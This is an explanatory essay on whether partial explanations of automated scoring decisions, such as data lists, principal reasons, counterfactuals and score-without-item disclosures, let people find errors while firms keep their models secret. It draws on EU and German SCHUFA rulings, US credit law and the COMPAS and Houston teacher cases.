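# Can people detect errors in automated decisions from explanations that protect trade secrets?

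## What is disclosed, what is kept secret, and what can go wrong

A scoring model is software that turns facts about a person into a number. Banks use these numbers to decide on loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and public agencies to grant or refuse services. Many firms keep the model secret and give the affected person only a copy of the data, a few reasons, or a sentence about what would have changed the result. A partial explanation is any account that reveals less than the full model and its weights.

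The person affected by a decision is mostly left to catch any mistake in it, so it matters how much such an explanation helps them. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, while the applicant has to find the error in a single decision.

### From facts to a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, supplies lenders with scores. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described a SCHUFA score as a forecast of how likely someone is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. The forecast rests on the assumption that if people with comparable characteristics repaid, this person probably will too.

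The outcome of an automated loan decision depends on inputs, weights and a threshold. The inputs are the facts the lender has on file, such as income. The weights determine how much each fact counts, and the threshold is the score needed for approval. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call setting the threshold an ethical choice because it determines how much risk of a wrong decision the lender will accept.

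A hypothetical lender scores applicants by a secret rule. It gives 2 points for every €1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 15 for every missed payment, adds 4 for every year at the current address, and accepts anyone with 50 points or more. Ana, an applicant, earns €30,000 a year and has lived at her address for one year. The lender's file shows two missed payments, but she has missed none.

| Input | Weight | On file | Points | In truth | Points |
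|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 per €1,000 | €30,000 | 60 | €30,000 | 60 |
| Missed payments | −15 each | 2 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Years at address | +4 each | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | 34 | | 64 |

The lender refuses her application because her score is 34. She would have passed by 14 points if her file had been correct. The lender calculated the score correctly from the file it had, and its rule may even be a good one.

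Many real models are far bigger than Ana's points rule. SCHUFA's previous method used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. But rules like Ana's do exist. In March, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported the introduction of a new SCHUFA score. SCHUFA describes it as twelve criteria with points that anyone can add up, on a scale from 100 to 999.

### What the firm keeps secret

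Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2016) protects information as a trade secret if people in the relevant trade do not generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

In a case before the CJEU, a lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which elements went into the calculation or how it weighted them.

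According to Blasek (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that SCHUFA could keep secret its score formula, the general values that feed into it, the weights, and the way it forms comparison groups. The regional court in Bayreuth still described this as the legal position in its judgment of 29 April 2025. It noted that only generalities were public, such as that defaults, insolvencies and frequent moves lower a score.

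In Ana's case, the numbers 2, 15, 4 and 50 are the lender's secret. The entry "two missed payments" is a claim about Ana, and a competitor would probably gain little from learning it. Personal data and trade secrets are sometimes harder to separate. SCHUFA also withheld its choice of inputs, which a complete list of the data used would reveal. In the EU, a trade secret can limit a person's access to their data but cannot justify refusing all information, a principle from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that the CJEU cited in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

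Firms defend secrecy by citing the risks of copying and gaming. Model copying means rebuilding a secret model from its answers and explanations. If Ana's lender let applicants try other values and see the resulting score, she could work out all three weights from four scores. She would need the score for her own file, then three more after changing her income, missed payments and years at the address one at a time, each by a single step. Yes-or-no answers would reveal less per try.

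Gaming means changing what the model measures without changing what the lender wants to predict. For example, an applicant who learns that each year at an address adds 4 points can keep an old address on the form, which doesn't affect their chance of repaying. Paying off a debt is not gaming, because it does change that chance. Huang and Grote add that gaming is easier for people who are already privileged, so disclosure could widen inequality.

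How serious these harms are is an empirical question. SCHUFA itself now says that consumers can calculate its new score from their own data. But that score was newly built and is much simpler, so explaining it does not reveal how the old one worked.

### What can go wrong

Ana's problem is a data error, which means that the inputs contain a wrong fact about the person. Freiesleben and colleagues describe ordinary causes, such as a file that is not updated after someone changes jobs, a credit history that contains the same entry twice, or a public record that belongs to another person of the same name. Applicants often cannot see such mistakes, because they know only the facts they supplied themselves.

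A model error is a wrong result produced from correct inputs because the rule is faulty for that case. Suppose an applicant earns €22,000, has never missed a payment and moved a year ago. The applicant scores 48 points and is refused. If the move was for a permanent job, the rule lowers the applicant's score for something that made repayment more likely.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. One is misjudging what would actually have happened, as when a lender rejects someone who would have repaid. The other is misjudging what the recorded facts support, as when people with those facts repay often enough to meet the lender's threshold but the model places them below it. Any lender with a threshold knows that it will refuse some people who would have repaid, and it need not treat each such refusal as a fault in the model. The applicant with the new job therefore has to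 present a fact that the model never used, the contract, and argue that it changes the forecast.

Spotting an error from an explanation can take expertise. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, Yaojun, because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to Yaojun. To object, Yaojun has to know about diet, anaemia and thalassaemia, and see that they are relevant to the prediction.

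Group bias is a pattern in which a model treats one group worse than another without justification. Ana's rule contains no field for nationality, but anyone who moved to the country last year gets at most 4 points for their address, however reliable they are. Whether this is bias depends on whether time at an address predicts repayment among newcomers, which nobody can tell from one file. A model can also perform similarly across groups and still give one applicant a different answer when only that applicant's race changes, as Huang and Grote note. Checking for this takes many tests, because a model might react to a combination of traits but to none of them alone. With ten yes-or-no traits, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to try.

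A firm may also give a misleading explanation, which is either a false account or a true one chosen to hide what drove the decision. Huang and Grote adopt the term "explanation hacking" for the second kind. The firm has a motive to mislead because it may lose trust or money if an applicant finds an error.

### Contesting a decision or adapting to it

Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong, whereas recourse means accepting it as valid and changing one's circumstances to get a better one. Ana could seek recourse by earning more, or she could contest the refusal to have it withdrawn and the two missed payments removed from her file.

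The same disclosure can work well for recourse and badly for contesting a decision, or the reverse. Recourse assumes that the applicant and lender are cooperating, and that the applicant trusts the model and wants advice. Someone contesting a decision starts out suspicious, and the lender may have reasons not to help. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the result, both so they could contest decisions and so they could seek recourse. Freiesleben and colleagues object that the paper never showed when a challenge on that basis should succeed, and that most of the technical work since has focused on recourse.

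Researchers also disagree about how much evidence a challenge needs. Huang and Grote ask only for a serious possibility of error, enough to prompt a review. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should lead decision makers, by their own standards, to reverse the decision. Information can easily be enough to justify a review but fall well short of proving the decision wrong.

### What each disclosure would tell Ana

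Suppose the lender gives Ana a list of the data it used: income of €30,000, two missed payments, and one year at her address. She can see the mistake at once without knowing any of the weights, but she can't tell whether it changed the decision. If she had earned €15,000, correcting the file would have raised her score from 4 points to 34, and she would still have been refused. To find out whether the mistake mattered, she needs the lender to run the application again with the corrected data.

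In the United States, credit law would entitle her to principal reasons, a short list of the factors that counted most against her. Official guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name factors that it actually scored but need not explain how or why they counted, so it may write "length of residence" and leave it there. (The Bureau withdrew its circulars on complex models in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons remains, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).)

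One method the guidance accepts is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 46 points for income, −6 for missed payments and 12 for length of residence. Ana scores 14 points above them on income, 24 below on missed payments and 8 below on length of residence. Her notice would list missed payments first, which should startle her, and then length of residence.

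A different error would have been harder for her to notice. If the file had her payments right but wrongly listed her income as €20,000, she would score 44, and the same method would produce "length of residence" and "income". Both would seem plausible to someone on a modest salary who has just moved. The notice would name income as a factor but leave out the recorded amount, which is the part that is wrong.

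Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the result. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant's age contributing 40% towards a rejection. Measured against the people who only just passed, Ana's numbers are +14, −24 and −8. From these she can see how heavily missed payments weighed, but still not that the lender has two on file. LIME, a widely used attribution method, instead runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the person's data and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Because the rule that scored Ana is already a weighted sum, LIME would return its weights, 2, −15 and 4, which are the lender's secret.

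A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The lender could tell Ana, "With an income of €38,000 you would have been accepted." This is true (76 − 30 + 4 = 50), but it hides the error, and she would think that she earns too little. It would be equally true to tell her that she would have been accepted with five years at her address. She would be alerted only if the lender told her that she would have been accepted with no missed payments, and a tool built for recourse may well leave that out because nobody can change their past payments.

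Huang and Grote make the same point with Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. The right counterfactual would reveal the mistake, but nothing ensures that she gets it, and asking her to check the record is easier and more reliable. Ana cannot tell whether her lender chose the income sentence to deflect her or the software produced it without anyone intending that, because the sentence reads the same in both cases.

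What-if access, which lets Ana enter other values and see what the model would have decided, helps her more. She doesn't have to suspect any particular entry. She enters her true circumstances, and the model accepts her, which conflicts with the refusal she received. For this to work, she must know which inputs the lender uses and how it defines them, such as whether a payment two days late counts as missed. Freiesleben and colleagues prove limits on what counterfactuals and attributions can establish, and they recommend giving people both their recorded data and a limited number of queries. With both, Ana could find the false entry and show that it decided the outcome.

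A model card is a short public document on a model's purpose, data, tested performance and limits. If the lender's card reported that the model was right for 95% of test applicants, Ana still could not tell whether it was wrong about her, and the error in her file would remain. But a card that gave error rates by group could point to a bias that the disclosures about her own case would not reveal.

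## The view that selected information is enough

People who think selected information is enough argue from cases like Ana's. She could find the two false missed payments in a list of her own data, without learning any of the weights in the lender's formula. She knows better than anyone whether she paid her bills, and seeing the formula would add nothing to that knowledge, but a competitor could use it. If Ana needs only the facts on file and their effect on the result, the lender can disclose those and keep the rest secret.

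### Explaining a decision without opening the model

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave this position its best-known form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They write that a person affected by a decision may want an explanation to understand why it was made, to find grounds to contest it, or to learn what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

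They also doubt that such an account would help a layperson much. Large models can have more than ten million parameters, while people can keep about seven things in working memory. Simplified stand-ins for a model may be accurate for one applicant and badly wrong for another with different data, and nobody had studied how to explain this to non-experts.

A counterfactual explanation states the result, the input values that led to it, and the result that other values would have produced with everything else unchanged. It does not disclose the model's inner workings. It describes what the model responds to, whether or not that factor should matter. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. A lender whose model had the same bias might have to tell a rejected applicant that a birthday in early January would have changed the result, which would give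 the applicant good reason to complain.

To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an altered record x′ that makes this expression as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The person's actual record is x. The model is f, with its weights held fixed, so f(x′) is the score for the altered record, and y′ is the score the person wanted. The squared term is large when f(x′) is far from y′. The term d(x, x′) measures how far the altered record is from the real one, and λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to that distance. The program finds the best x′, raises λ, and searches again until the score is close enough to y′. It runs several times from random starting points, so it can produce several counterfactuals for the same person.

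Much depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest this one:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each input k, the program divides the size of the change by MADₖ, the median absolute deviation. This is the median of the distances between each person's value in the dataset and the median value for that input. A change of €8,000 in income therefore counts as small if incomes typically vary by that much. The program then adds up the results for all inputs. Adding absolute rather than squared changes tends to leave most inputs unchanged, so the explanation fits into a short sentence.

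Suppose the median absolute deviation among applicants to Ana's lender is €8,000 for income and three years for time at an address. It is zero for missed payments, because more than half of the applicants have never missed one. The formula would then divide by zero, so the programmer has to choose a substitute, say 1. If any score of 50 or more counts as reaching the target, three of the possible changes compare as follows.

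| Change to Ana's file | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €38,000, up from €30,000 | 50 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |
| Five years at her address, up from one | 50 | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 |
| No missed payments, down from two | 64 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |

The nearest counterfactual concerns income and does not reveal the error. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the smallest change may not be the most helpful to report, and recommend giving people several diverse counterfactuals. Given all three, Ana would learn that the lender's records show missed payments.

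They present finding errors as one of the method's purposes. People can use a counterfactual to audit their own data, because it identifies the entries on which the decision depended. This purpose is also part of their defence against the complaint that the method changes one input while holding related ones fixed. When someone changes jobs, their income and address may change together. But a typing mistake in the income field doesn't change the address, so a method that treats inputs as independent suits the search for data errors. Critics dispute how much someone can prove with a counterfactual.

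Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and law school admission test (LSAT) scores. Even this network had 941 weights. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced nonsense, such as an earlier grade average of 8.4 for a student whose real average was 2.7. With the distance above, it produced usable sentences. For example, one Black student would have received an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 on the LSAT instead of 28.

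From that sentence, the student can tell that the model treated them differently because of race, without seeing the model's weights. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to reveal more about systematic bias than explanations of single decisions do.

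They wanted people to receive counterfactuals unconditionally, whether or not the decision was favourable and whether or not a human took part. They read the GDPR as containing no binding right to an explanation, and thought any such right would cover few decisions. The courts have since moved some way towards what they proposed.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

American lenders have selectively disclosed the reasons for their decisions since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The commentary on the regulation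 advises giving no more than four reasons, but the regulation sets no maximum.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes the notice more useful for finding errors. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied the report. It must also tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute inaccurate entries. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, again usually no more than four.

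If Ana lived in the United States and the missed payments came from a credit agency, her notice would name missed payments first and direct her to the agency's file. She would find both entries there and could dispute them, and the agency would normally have 30 days to investigate. The list of reasons only has to direct her to the right part of the file, so it doesn't have to prove anything.

The arrangement is weaker when the lender itself made the mistake, for instance by recording Ana's income as €20,000. US credit reports do not normally list income, so she could read her whole report without finding the error. She would have to think to ask the lender which figure it had used.

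In a 2022 circular on AI-based refusals, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the complexity of their model did not excuse a missing or vague reason. In a 2023 circular, it added that the reasons on its sample form were not automatically sufficient. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of what they bought and where could not simply write "purchasing history". The Bureau has since withdrawn both circulars, but lenders must still give specific reasons under the statute and Regulation B.

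### What the EU Court of Justice requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

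The Court of Justice answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. A general account of scoring would not meet this standard, because it would leave out the customer's data and how those data affected the result.

The judges also held that simply communicating the algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company therefore cannot satisfy the duty by handing over code, and the person has a right to an understandable account of the method, not to the formula itself. This fits the argument Wachter and colleagues had made about laypeople eight years earlier, though they thought the GDPR did not give anyone a binding right to an explanation.

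The Court also came close to their remedy when it suggested that one appropriate way to explain a decision is to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. It prescribed no format, and a counterfactual, what-if access or a list of each entry's effects would all fit the description. Because the explanation has to enable the person to challenge the decision, advice on how to do better next time would probably not be enough by itself. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

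### The score without each item

Two months later, a German regional court ordered SCHUFA to follow this suggestion. A woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000. All of them refused, some citing her poor SCHUFA score and others giving no reason. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) required SCHUFA to tell her which scores it had passed on, which of her stored data it had used for each, and what the score would have been without each item of data.

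The judges thought the mathematical derivation would be useless to her but certainly useful to outsiders interested in SCHUFA's secrets. They did not see how anyone could rebuild the system from the answers they had ordered SCHUFA to give. They also supposed that SCHUFA's market position depends less on its software than on the many businesses that regularly send it data. SCHUFA had announced that it would provide comparable information in future cases.

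If Ana's lender had to follow the same order, she would receive something like this:

| Item left out | Score without it | Difference from 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €30,000 | −26 | −60 |
| First missed payment | 49 | +15 |
| Second missed payment | 49 | +15 |
| One year at her address | 30 | −4 |

Ana would see that two payments were wrongly recorded as missed, and that each had cost her 15 points. She could spot a wrong income just as easily, because the list, unlike the US notice, includes the recorded amount.

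She could still be wrong about whether the mistake mattered. Removing just one of the missed payments would have raised her score to 49, one point short of acceptance, so neither entry seems decisive. She would have passed only if both were removed, with a score of 64. She can work this out by adding the two differences, but only because her lender's rule is a simple sum. She would also need to know the threshold of 50, which the order does not cover.

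Suppose the lender subtracted 30 points for any history of missed payments, however many there were. Removing one of Ana's two entries would then change nothing, and the list would show a score of 34 beside each, as if neither had any effect. The court therefore requires SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and state the score without the whole group, which for Ana would be 64.

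The judges did not specify what should replace an item that SCHUFA leaves out. Under Ana's rule, a missing income earns no points, so her €30,000 seems to have raised her score by 60 points. But some models cannot run without an income. If the lender substituted an average income of €35,000, her score "without" her own income would be 44, and her €30,000 would seem to have lowered it by 10 points. Both figures are correct, and to interpret either, she needs to know which comparison the lender chose.

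LG Bayreuth awarded the woman €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness caused by not knowing which data counted for or against her. The court thought that the banks might well have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the rules. She had also accused SCHUFA of using her age and sex in the score. SCHUFA said that it used them only to identify people, and the court dismissed that part of her claim. The order at least requires SCHUFA to list the data it used, with a number beside each item, so she can compare the list with SCHUFA's denial.

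### A duty for scores that decided a contract

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four similar cases on 21 October 2026. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with their stored data and the scores it had passed on to businesses over the previous twelve months. Schebitz notes in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026) that the letters also listed the types of data used and the default risk that SCHUFA associated with each. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores from the data, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ruled in their favour.

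SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the Dresden court has to hear the cases again. But Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the written reasons went against SCHUFA on secrecy. Where a score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must tell the person how it rated each type of data and the relative weight of those ratings. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The same court's 2014 ruling, which predates the GDPR, had allowed SCHUFA to keep its weights secret.

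SCHUFA won because the duty applies only if the score was decisive for a contract. The judges also questioned whether the duty extends to the base score, which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. People have to show that the score was decisive, but according to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), they initially need to show only that SCHUFA sent a business a score and that the business made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. According to Rijo, the judges named six higher regional courts that had required too much proof of this from consumers.

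Where the duty applies, the letters from 2023 fall short of it. Dresden must decide how much detail SCHUFA has to add. The Federal Court's wording refers to types of data, while the Bayreuth order covers every item, and the difference could matter to someone like Ana. She has no payment defaults, so she would be alarmed to hear that "payment defaults" had counted heavily against her. Someone who had missed one payment but had three missed payments on file would find the same statement unsurprising, and would notice the mistake only by checking the entries.

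In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the rulings, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the lighter burden of proof but objects that people have to suffer a concrete disadvantage before they can examine the calculation. By then the loan has fallen through or someone else has the flat. This requirement departs from the unconditional explanations that Wachter and colleagues had in mind.

The condition is less of an obstacle to finding data errors, though, because the GDPR's right to a copy of one's data does not depend on a refusal. SCHUFA had already given the four claimants their stored data. Ana could ask for her file before applying anywhere and find the missed payments in it. She could not learn beforehand how much they would count against her, which would matter more if she had a dozen doubtful entries and had to decide which to pursue first.

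### The rules since 20 November 2026

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. It is part of the law that implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive and is meant to create legal certainty after the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, supported that aim but criticised the February draft, especially its blanket ban on using address data.

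It is unclear whether a ban of this kind would affect Ana's 4 points for each year at her address. The Bayreuth judges doubted that a request about "address data" covered the number of someone's previous addresses. They also saw no reason why SCHUFA should not count those addresses, since no one had disputed its statement that people who move often tend to miss payments or be harder for creditors to reach.

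The directive itself, (EU) 2023/2225, places duties on lenders, so it fits Ana's case, where the lender did its own scoring. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, the applicant can ask for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing. The applicant can also give their own view and request a review of the decision. A lender that refuses someone after consulting a credit database must tell them the result, which database it was, and the categories of data it considered. As in the United States, the applicant is told where to find their file as well as being given an explanation.

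Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems used in credit and employment. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, which is in a later chapter. Under the proposal, the article would take effect before the rules that define the high-risk systems it covers.

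The date makes little difference for borrowers, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive cover most of what Ana would want to ask. Article 86 offers more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected on an AI system's advice, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply when a human makes the final choice.

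### Do people find errors in their own files?

Selected information would be of little use if people could not recognise mistakes in it. The best evidence that they can comes from a 2012 report to Congress on the accuracy of credit reports by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The study had 1,001 participants, drawn at random from people with credit files, and covered 2,968 reports from the three national credit agencies. A trained assistant helped each participant check their reports for possible errors. Participants who found one that could affect their credit score disputed it, and the researchers compared their scores before and after the agencies responded.

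| Outcome | Share of all participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially material error | 26% |
| An agency changed a report after a dispute | 21% |
| Credit score changed as a result | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 5% |

About four in five of the people who suspected a material error got at least one report changed, without having seen any weights or formula. This strongly supports showing people their data, and it doesn't depend on hypothetical cases or on how well anyone understands a model.

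The last row of the table supports the second half of the view, that people should also learn what effect each entry had. Most of the errors that participants found did not move them into a better risk category, so a list of data alone would have left many of them unsure whether a mistake had harmed them. The Bayreuth order is designed to give people that information.

The study is limited evidence about someone reading a file alone, because the participants had expert help and were looking for errors at the researchers' request. A changed report is not proof of an error, because an agency may delete an entry when the lender that reported it fails to respond in time. An agency may also wrongly confirm a false entry. In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC contacted 121 participants whose disputes the agencies had not fully resolved in their favour. Of these, 84 still believed that some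 of the information was wrong, and half of them intended to give up the dispute.

The study also tested only one kind of disclosure. Participants read entries about their own accounts, which they were well placed to judge. They did not receive principal reasons or counterfactuals, so the results cannot show that those would have helped people find the same errors. And if a faulty rule had produced a wrong score from a correct file, the file would have looked fine to everyone involved.

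In a 2024 survey by the non-profit organisation Consumer Reports and the campaign group WorkMoney, more than 4,000 volunteers checked their own credit reports. At least one error turned up for 44% of them, and 27% found a mistake serious enough that it could hurt them financially. The second figure is close to the FTC's 26%, but this may be a coincidence, because people who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer and nobody verified the errors they reported. Still, these volunteers found entries they believed to be wrong without help from a trained assistant.

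## The view that the whole decision rule must be open

Under an order like the one from Bayreuth, Ana would learn that her score without one of the missed payments would have been 49. But her lender calculates that figure, and she has no way to check it. If the software used a wrong weight, the list would repeat the mistake, and every entry would still look right. People who want the whole rule open argue that she can check the decision only by recomputing it, which requires the weights and the threshold as well as her data.

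Those who hold this view accept that people can find false entries in their own files. They are more concerned that a person must then show that the false entry affected the decision.

### A wrong answer in a prisoner's risk assessment

COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts, prisons and parole boards use to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. Staff fill in a questionnaire about the person, and the program turns the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the weights it gives the answers as a trade secret.

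The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). In 2016 a parole board refused to release him despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. His COMPAS score was high. When he went through the completed questionnaire, he found that the evaluator had wrongly recorded that he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues, although he had gone years without an infraction.

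Rodriguez could show that the answer was wrong. He compared his assessment with those of other prisoners and came to believe that the answer counted heavily, but without the weights he could not prove that it had raised his score. He failed to get the score corrected. The board released him in 2017, after a later hearing.

Northpointe had published the general form of one of its scores, the one for violent reoffending:

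score = −w₁ · age − w₂ · age at first arrest + w₃ · history of violence + w₄ · vocational and educational problems + w₅ · history of noncompliance

This partial explanation is fairly generous, since it includes the factors and the direction in which each one counts. Suppose that a wrong answer adds one point to someone's history of noncompliance, and that their total is 0.3 above the cut-off for "high risk". The error changed their category only if w₅ is greater than 0.3. The person knows neither w₅ nor the cut-off, so they can't use the formula to find out whether the error made a difference.

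The published formula may not be accurate. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct parts of COMPAS from the records of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida. The formula implies that scores fall with age in a straight line, but the scores in these records did not appear to. Some people with long criminal records had low scores, and the researchers could not tell whether these were data errors or intended results. Equivant's staff disputed the paper's account of COMPAS. A prisoner who has only their own record could not attempt even this partial reconstruction, which required thousands.

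Rudin and her co-authors also worry about typing mistakes, because the full questionnaire has 137 items. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about three in four questionnaires would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75). Equivant has said that only six inputs feed into its recidivism score and that most of the other items assess people's needs. That makes a harmful mistake less likely, but someone who finds a wrong answer may not know whether it affected the score.

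Rodriguez's case is weaker support for full openness than it appears. He didn't strictly need the weights, because staff could have changed one answer and run the program again, as Ana's lender could with her corrected file. Someone who thinks selected information is enough would say he only needed a right to a rerun. Supporters of an open rule can reply that he would still have depended on staff who had shown little interest in correcting the answer. With the weights and cut-offs, he could have worked out the result himself and brought it to the hearing.

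### Trade secrets in criminal cases

Wexler writes mainly about the trade secret privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the owner of a secret refuse to reveal it in court. In 2015 a California appeals court let the developer of a DNA analysis program withhold its source code from Martell Chubbs, whom prosecutors had charged with a 1977 murder. The program had linked him to the crime scene. Wexler argues that using the privilege against criminal defendants is harmful, ahistorical and unnecessary.

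She thinks it unnecessary because criminal courts already have ways to protect a secret. A judge can refuse a request for irrelevant material. If the material is relevant, the judge can order the defence to use it only for the case and show it to nobody else, and can close the courtroom while witnesses discuss it. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking an unfair advantage, and a murder defendant is not competing with the company that makes the DNA software.

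Where a court recognises the privilege, the accused typically has to show that they need the information before they can see it. This causes part of the harm, because it is hard to explain why a particular line of code matters without having read it. Rodriguez had much the same problem with his weights. Wexler also expects companies to claim secrecy too often, because a successful claim spares them scrutiny and has few drawbacks for them.

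She argues that the privilege developed mainly in disputes between businesses and was extended to criminal cases only recently. This history counters the claim that courts have always balanced secrecy against the rights of the accused in this way.

Wexler would have developers disclose the rule under a protective order to one defendant and the defence's experts, without publishing it. That is enough for them to recompute the decision. But this requires a court case, a lawyer and probably an expert, and Ana, who was refused a loan, is unlikely to have any of these.

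### Performance scores that teachers could not recompute

The Houston school district in Texas rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a system run by the software company SAS. EVAAS estimates how much a teacher's pupils improved in standardised tests compared with pupils elsewhere in the state. The district wanted to use the scores to dismiss ineffective teachers. SAS treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not check or audit the results.

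The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith started from the principle that teachers with a contract have a constitutionally protected interest in keeping their jobs. Before a public employer takes away such a job, it must explain its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them.

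Smith then considered errors that could arise from wrongly entered data or faulty code. The district admitted that mistakes happened and told teachers that it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which could alter every other teacher's score. Smith described this as a "house-of-cards fragility". Because each score depended on all the others, a teacher would need the data behind everyone's scores to verify that her own was correct.

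The teachers' expert testified that nobody could replicate the scores without the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions, and the district did not rebut this. Smith concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct and that the district could therefore dismiss someone by mistake, so the claim could go to trial.

He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public agency bases such decisions on a secret algorithm incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". A company can then keep its secret but may lose the agency as a customer, because people are entitled to check the agency's decisions.

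The ruling has limits as a precedent. Smith rejected the union's other main claims, including the argument that using the scores at all was irrational, and the case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not verify the scores, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The constitutional duty binds only public bodies, so a private lender could refuse Ana without meeting it.

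An open rule lets people check their results only if it is simple enough to apply and needs only information that one person has. Ana's points depend only on her own file, so anyone who knows the rule can recompute her score. A Houston teacher would have needed a lot of data about other teachers and their pupils, which raises a privacy problem that publishing the formula would not solve.

### Rudin's case for simple models

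In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for building simple models from the start. She objects to the common practice of building a complicated model and then adding a second, simpler one to explain it. A second model that always agreed with the first would make the first unnecessary. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and people who receive its explanations can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

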